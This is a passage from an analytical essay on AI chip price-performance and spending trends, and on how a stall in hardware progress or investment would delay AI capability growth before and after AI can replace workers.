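- 2025: ln 1.56 / ln 2.82 = 0.445/1.036 = 43%

Improvements in price-performance account for the other 29% and 57%. If chips had offered no more compute per dollar in 2025 than in 2024, the same spending would have raised compute sales only 1.56-fold.

The shares of growth due to spending and to hardware progress depend on which quarters one compares. If one compares third quarters, spending accounts for 85% of the growth from 2023 to 2024 and 36% from 2024 to 2025. Spending's share still falls, but a single year's split is a weak basis for a forecast. The figures also count chips when they are sold, which may be months before they enter service. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay manufacturers, so a shift towards those chips looks like hardware progress even if it only avoids Nvidia's profit margin.

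The calculation also treats spending and price-performance as separate causes, but better chips attract more spending, which funds further chip development.

### Why the gains come in spurts

A chip's performance per dollar changes little once it is on sale. The H100's rose about 25% in three years, as its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose. Average performance per dollar jumps when buyers switch to a new generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later, while the H100 and the similar H200 fell from 51% to 1%.

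The average chip bought in late 2025 scored 2.32, almost the same as the best Blackwell chip, the GB300, at 2.33. Switching the remaining buyers to the GB300 would have added almost nothing, so the next jump had to come from a newer generation or cheaper suppliers. A few flat quarters are therefore poor evidence that hardware progress has stopped.

Cost-effectiveness also grew by an average of 49% a year over a longer period. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective nine years later. Two chips from one company don't establish a trend, but they make it less likely that the growth since 2023 is a short-term fluke.

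### Whether price-performance can keep rising

Progress in price-performance comes from several sources, and some of them can run out while others continue.

The oldest source of hardware progress is smaller transistors. In 2023 Constantin gave two reasons to expect shrinking to end around 2030. When the part of a transistor that controls the current is only 4 or 5 nanometres long, random heat can switch the transistor on and off. Chipmakers also print circuits with light, and they can't print features much smaller than its wavelength. New materials might get around the heat problem, but making one tiny transistor in a laboratory is far easier than making billions on a chip.

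Designers can also fit more transistors into a chip by stacking them in layers. Constantin thought this could raise density at least tenfold by 2030. However, *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a review of the next decade of AI hardware, warns that dense stacks are harder to cool, and that power and heat already limit AI performance. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites projections of a trillion transistors per processor by the early 2030s, up from more than 10 billion in 2020, but notes that performance no longer rises in proportion to transistor count.

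Better chip design gets more operations from the same transistors. Constantin estimated that specialised AI chips could bring up to a tenfold gain. This gain is limited because a chip that already does little except multiply numbers has few unnecessary parts left to remove.

AI developers have also gained speed by using shorter numbers, but Epoch AI's 49% figure leaves this out. A chip can do roughly four times as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and many AI models still work well with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers, which cancels this advantage. So the price of useful AI computation has probably fallen faster than Epoch AI's figure shows. But developers can only halve the length twice more, from four bits to one, and models may perform poorly before they reach one bit.

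Lower profit margins could make chips cheaper even if the technology stopped improving. Nesov (2025) calculates in *Slowdown After 2028* that if 90% of an H100 server's price were profit, removing that profit would cut the cost of a large training system by 62%. Buyers would get about 2.6 times as much compute for their money, a one-time gain equal to just under three years of ordinary hardware progress.

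Memory may be the hardest part to make cheaper. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), the fast memory in AI chips became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks of memory are harder to make. Ordinary memory fell to about half its 2022 price over a similar period. *The Kernel's Write* (2026), however, describes ordinary memory's cost per bit as flat for more than a decade, for physical reasons that new factories won't remove. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the recent fall was part of a price cycle, which is plausible because module prices doubled in early 2026. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on chip design, also finds that cost reductions have slowed as memory cells approach their physical limits.

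Memory makes up nearly half the manufacturing cost of a chip like the B200, so if it never gets cheaper, halving the cost of everything else would lower the total by only about a quarter. Even if the processors were free, the total would fall by no more than about half, unless designers found ways to use less memory per operation.

Forecasts based on memory speed have been too pessimistic before, though. Constantin calculated that if memory speed kept to its old trend, the compute used to train the largest models could grow only threefold by 2030, and something like GPT-5 might arrive in 2040. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown fivefold every year since 2020, and OpenAI has already moved on to GPT-6.

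Price-performance will probably keep improving with the next generation of chips, but somewhat more slowly. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, estimates that Nvidia's Rubin chips do 3.5 times as many 4-bit operations as the GB200 for about 1.9 times the yearly cost, including the data centre. Operations per dollar would then rise by a factor of 1.8, or 34% a year if Rubin systems arrive in quantity two years after GB200 systems. The physical limits make a slowdown more likely than not in the 2030s, but a complete halt would be surprising because engineers have often found new sources of progress.

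### How a spending stall could slow hardware progress

A halt in spending and a halt in hardware progress might be linked. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, and each improvement tends to take more research than the last. If spending on chips stopped growing, research budgets would probably stop growing too, and hardware progress could fade when AI developers needed it most. Phone makers also help pay for better manufacturing, but AI and other high-performance chips now bring in most of TSMC's revenue.

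How quickly progress would fade depends on how much research each improvement takes. At Davidson and Halperin's historical rate of five doublings of chip performance per doubling of accumulated research, that research has to grow 8% a year to keep price-performance rising 49% a year, which is 40% when continuously compounded. If the yearly research budget then froze, the accumulated total would keep rising by the same amount each year, but that amount would be a shrinking share of the total. After t years, the continuously compounded growth rate of price-performance would be

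**40%/(1 + 0.08t)**

After ten years, price-performance would still be rising 25% a year, so a frozen budget would slow progress gradually. If chips have become harder to improve, so that a doubling of research now brings only two doublings of performance, the 0.08 becomes 0.2 and progress falls to 14% a year after ten years.

Long development times would delay the effect further, because manufacturing processes that TSMC began developing during the boom would still arrive in the early 2030s. Cutting research budgets would slow progress more than freezing them. Halving budgets would eventually halve the rate of progress, even if chips were no harder to improve than before.

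Hardware progress could also speed up if AI takes over chip research. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model combined this possibility with AI research on software. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, start from the effective compute of the largest training run, which is its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up research on both chips and algorithms.

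| Yearly growth in the largest training run | Decade before 2023 | During takeoff, in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.2-fold | 2-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Algorithms | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Effective compute | 10-fold | 20-fold |

Davidson's middle estimate was that AI able to do every task would need about 3,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grew 20-fold a year, as in his table, takeoff would last about three years. Without hardware progress, it would grow about 12.6-fold a year, and takeoff would last only about half a year longer. If spending also stalled, takeoff would last 4.4 years, provided algorithms kept improving 6.3-fold a year.

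In the model, hardware progress speeds up sharply as full automation approaches. Compute per dollar doubles every 3.1 years a decade before full automation, but every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every four months in the final year. AI might well redesign chips that fast, but factories would still have to make them. The model also assumes no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work. Davidson listed the limits of Moore's law and the time needed to build new factories as reasons why later progress might be slower.

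The 1.7-year doubling time since 2023 is faster than the model's starting rate mostly because of the switch to Blackwell, so it isn't a sign that AI has taken over chip research.

### A stall before AI can replace workers

If hardware stops improving before AI can do people's jobs, developers have less compute for training and experiments than they otherwise would, so capable AI arrives later. The slowdown would be gradual at first because existing chips keep working. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so chips sold that year made up about two-thirds of the stock at the end of it. If sales stayed at that level and nothing wore out, the stock would still grow 67% the next year, 40% the year after and 29% the year after that. If a fifth of the stock wore out each year, it would eventually level off at 3.3 times its size at the end of 2025.

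Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs for it. Their model has two equations. The time horizon H depends on training compute C and software efficiency A, and software efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of X, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

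growth in H = γ × (growth in C + growth in A)

growth in A = (λ/β) × growth in X

As before, λ/β measures how well research pays off. If training and experiments always get the same shares of total compute, C and X grow at the same rate, and

**growth in H = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth in compute**

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon whatever the multiplier's exact value, because software progress slows along with hardware.

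This result rests on the assumption that software research needs only experiments. Adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference in the model, so the model rules out a software explosion from the start. In a version where human researchers also matter, Whitfill and colleagues find that halving compute growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version still leaves out AI researchers, who could multiply much faster than people.

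A test of one part of the model used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some flattening among the largest models. Correcting for the amount of training data removed part of the flattening. If the rest is real, slower compute growth would cause longer delays.

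Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows around 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress they require comes after growth slows.

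The forecast assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate, so the whole delay comes from slower growth in spending. A halt in hardware progress would make the delay longer.

Nesov's 2025 scenario also starts from the cost of training systems. The compute of the largest systems grew 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while their cost more than doubled each year. On that trend, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would require AI to have become far more useful by then. If spending stopped growing after 2028, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, at about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until about 2050.

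With flat spending, all growth after 2028 in this scenario comes from better hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would end that growth. A reader of the essay suggested a milder slowdown, in which chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and efficiency grows 1.2-fold. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years, or 29 years if only production grew.

Any of these slowdowns would take time to affect AI progress. Another reader guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its speed, partly because researchers would learn to use their existing chips better.

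### The forecasts and the results of 2026

Time horizons have grown much faster than Whitfill and colleagues' model would predict from compute alone. Their starting point was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. In early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies reached the limit of how much compute they could shift into reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful answers. Growth hadn't slowed by November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths are doubling every 3.6 months, or again about tenfold a year.

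The logarithmic growth rate of the time horizon has almost doubled. Under the model, the growth rate of compute should have almost doubled too, but training compute has stayed on its fivefold trend, and growth in compute sales has slowed since 2023. Something other than more compute must have contributed, such as reinforcement learning or AI's own help with research.

Measurement problems don't explain the gap. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, which makes progress through that range look faster than it was. But the recent gains are on tasks that take hours or days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changes the doubling time by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves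 could be 2.3 times too high or too low.

At the current, faster pace, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by the middle of 2027, so a slowdown that starts in 2028 would come too late to delay this. Even at the old pace, AI would reach that point by early 2028. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly expectations have moved. The old trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours or so by March, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

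AI is much less reliable at work inside companies than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff actually gave to AI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. OpenAI's data imply a time horizon of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's imply about nine minutes.

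Going from a horizon of 12 minutes to one of a month takes almost ten doublings. That would take until late 2029 at the current benchmark pace and until mid-2032 at the old one. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the forecasts predicted. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore come before the horizon reaches a month, and could still cause a long delay.

Tasks without a checkable answer may take longer still. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models tried to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

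The strongest evidence against the model's central assumption is the speedup at Anthropic. METR estimated in November that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. They now think AI has a 35% to 65% chance of being able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

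If AI researchers are already speeding up progress that much, software progress no longer depends on compute growth alone, and a hardware stall would delay it less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate. But the estimate covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3-fold to threefold. Naam also points out that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report.

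Nesov's scenario has held up better, though the expected slowdown now looks milder. In the 2026 update, the compute for the main phase of training the largest models is estimated at 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 2026, 2 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031, or growth of 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year afterwards. The 2028 figure is less than half of Nesov's 2025 estimate, but growth after 2028 is far above 1.4-fold a year.

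Construction has also gone faster than some forecasters expected. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion data centre, which would have more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre.

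The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) considered it plausible that progress would slow, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Results since then suggest acceleration for work that computers can check. For other work, a stall in the next few years could still delay the point at which AI can replace workers.

### A stall after AI can replace workers

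If hardware stops improving after AI can replace workers, AI workers can still earn money, buy more chips at the old price and improve their own software. The halt fixes the hardware cost of an AI worker, so growth depends heavily on when it happens. Five more years of progress at 49% a year would make the same AI worker about seven times cheaper. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with a savings rate of 20%, cutting the cost of a worker from $110,000 to $15,000 raises growth from 7% to 30%.

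A late halt is therefore much less damaging than an early one, even though hardware stops improving in both cases. In Hanson's model, however, growth eventually falls back to about 4%, whatever the price of hardware when it stops improving.

Software could keep lowering the cost of each AI worker. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption is less restrictive at this stage, because owners who reinvest keep adding chips, and researchers can use some of them for experiments. But if chips stop improving, the amount of work they do per watt stops rising too, so the electricity supply has to grow as fast as the number of chips.

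The halt might not last. If a shortage of research money caused it, AI researchers could end it. By the same historical estimate, doubling the research effort would at first raise the yearly gain in price-performance from 49% to about 120%, once the results reached the factories. If physical limits caused the halt, more research would help only if it found a different way to compute.

A stall in outside spending also does less harm at this stage, because AI workers' own earnings still buy chips, though more slowly.

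The table below compares the cases using simple calculations. For a stall before AI can replace workers, it shows how long yearly sales of compute would take to grow tenfold if either hardware progress or spending growth stopped and the other continued at its 2025 rate. At 2024 rates, this would take 2.5 years if hardware stalled and 6.3 years if spending did, the reverse of the order at 2025 rates.

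For a stall after AI can replace workers, the table uses the hypothetical AI worker introduced at the start. This worker costs $100,000 to equip and leaves $35,000 a year to reinvest, and a fifth of the hardware goes out of use each year. Outside investors match every dollar that owners reinvest until spending stalls, when they stop investing. Hardware improves 49% a year unless it stalls, while earnings and software stay constant. The table also assumes that chip factories can always meet demand, so its largest figures are too optimistic about supply. The starting cost matters as much as the stalls. If the worker cost $50,000 to equip, the number of AI workers would grow almost eightfold in five years even if both hardware progress and spending stalled.

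| What stalls | Before AI can replace workers: time for yearly compute sales to grow tenfold | After: growth in the number of AI workers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2 years | 86-fold |
| Hardware progress | 5.2 years | 8-fold |
| Spending | 3.9 years | 12-fold |
| Both | Never; the stock of compute levels off | 2-fold |
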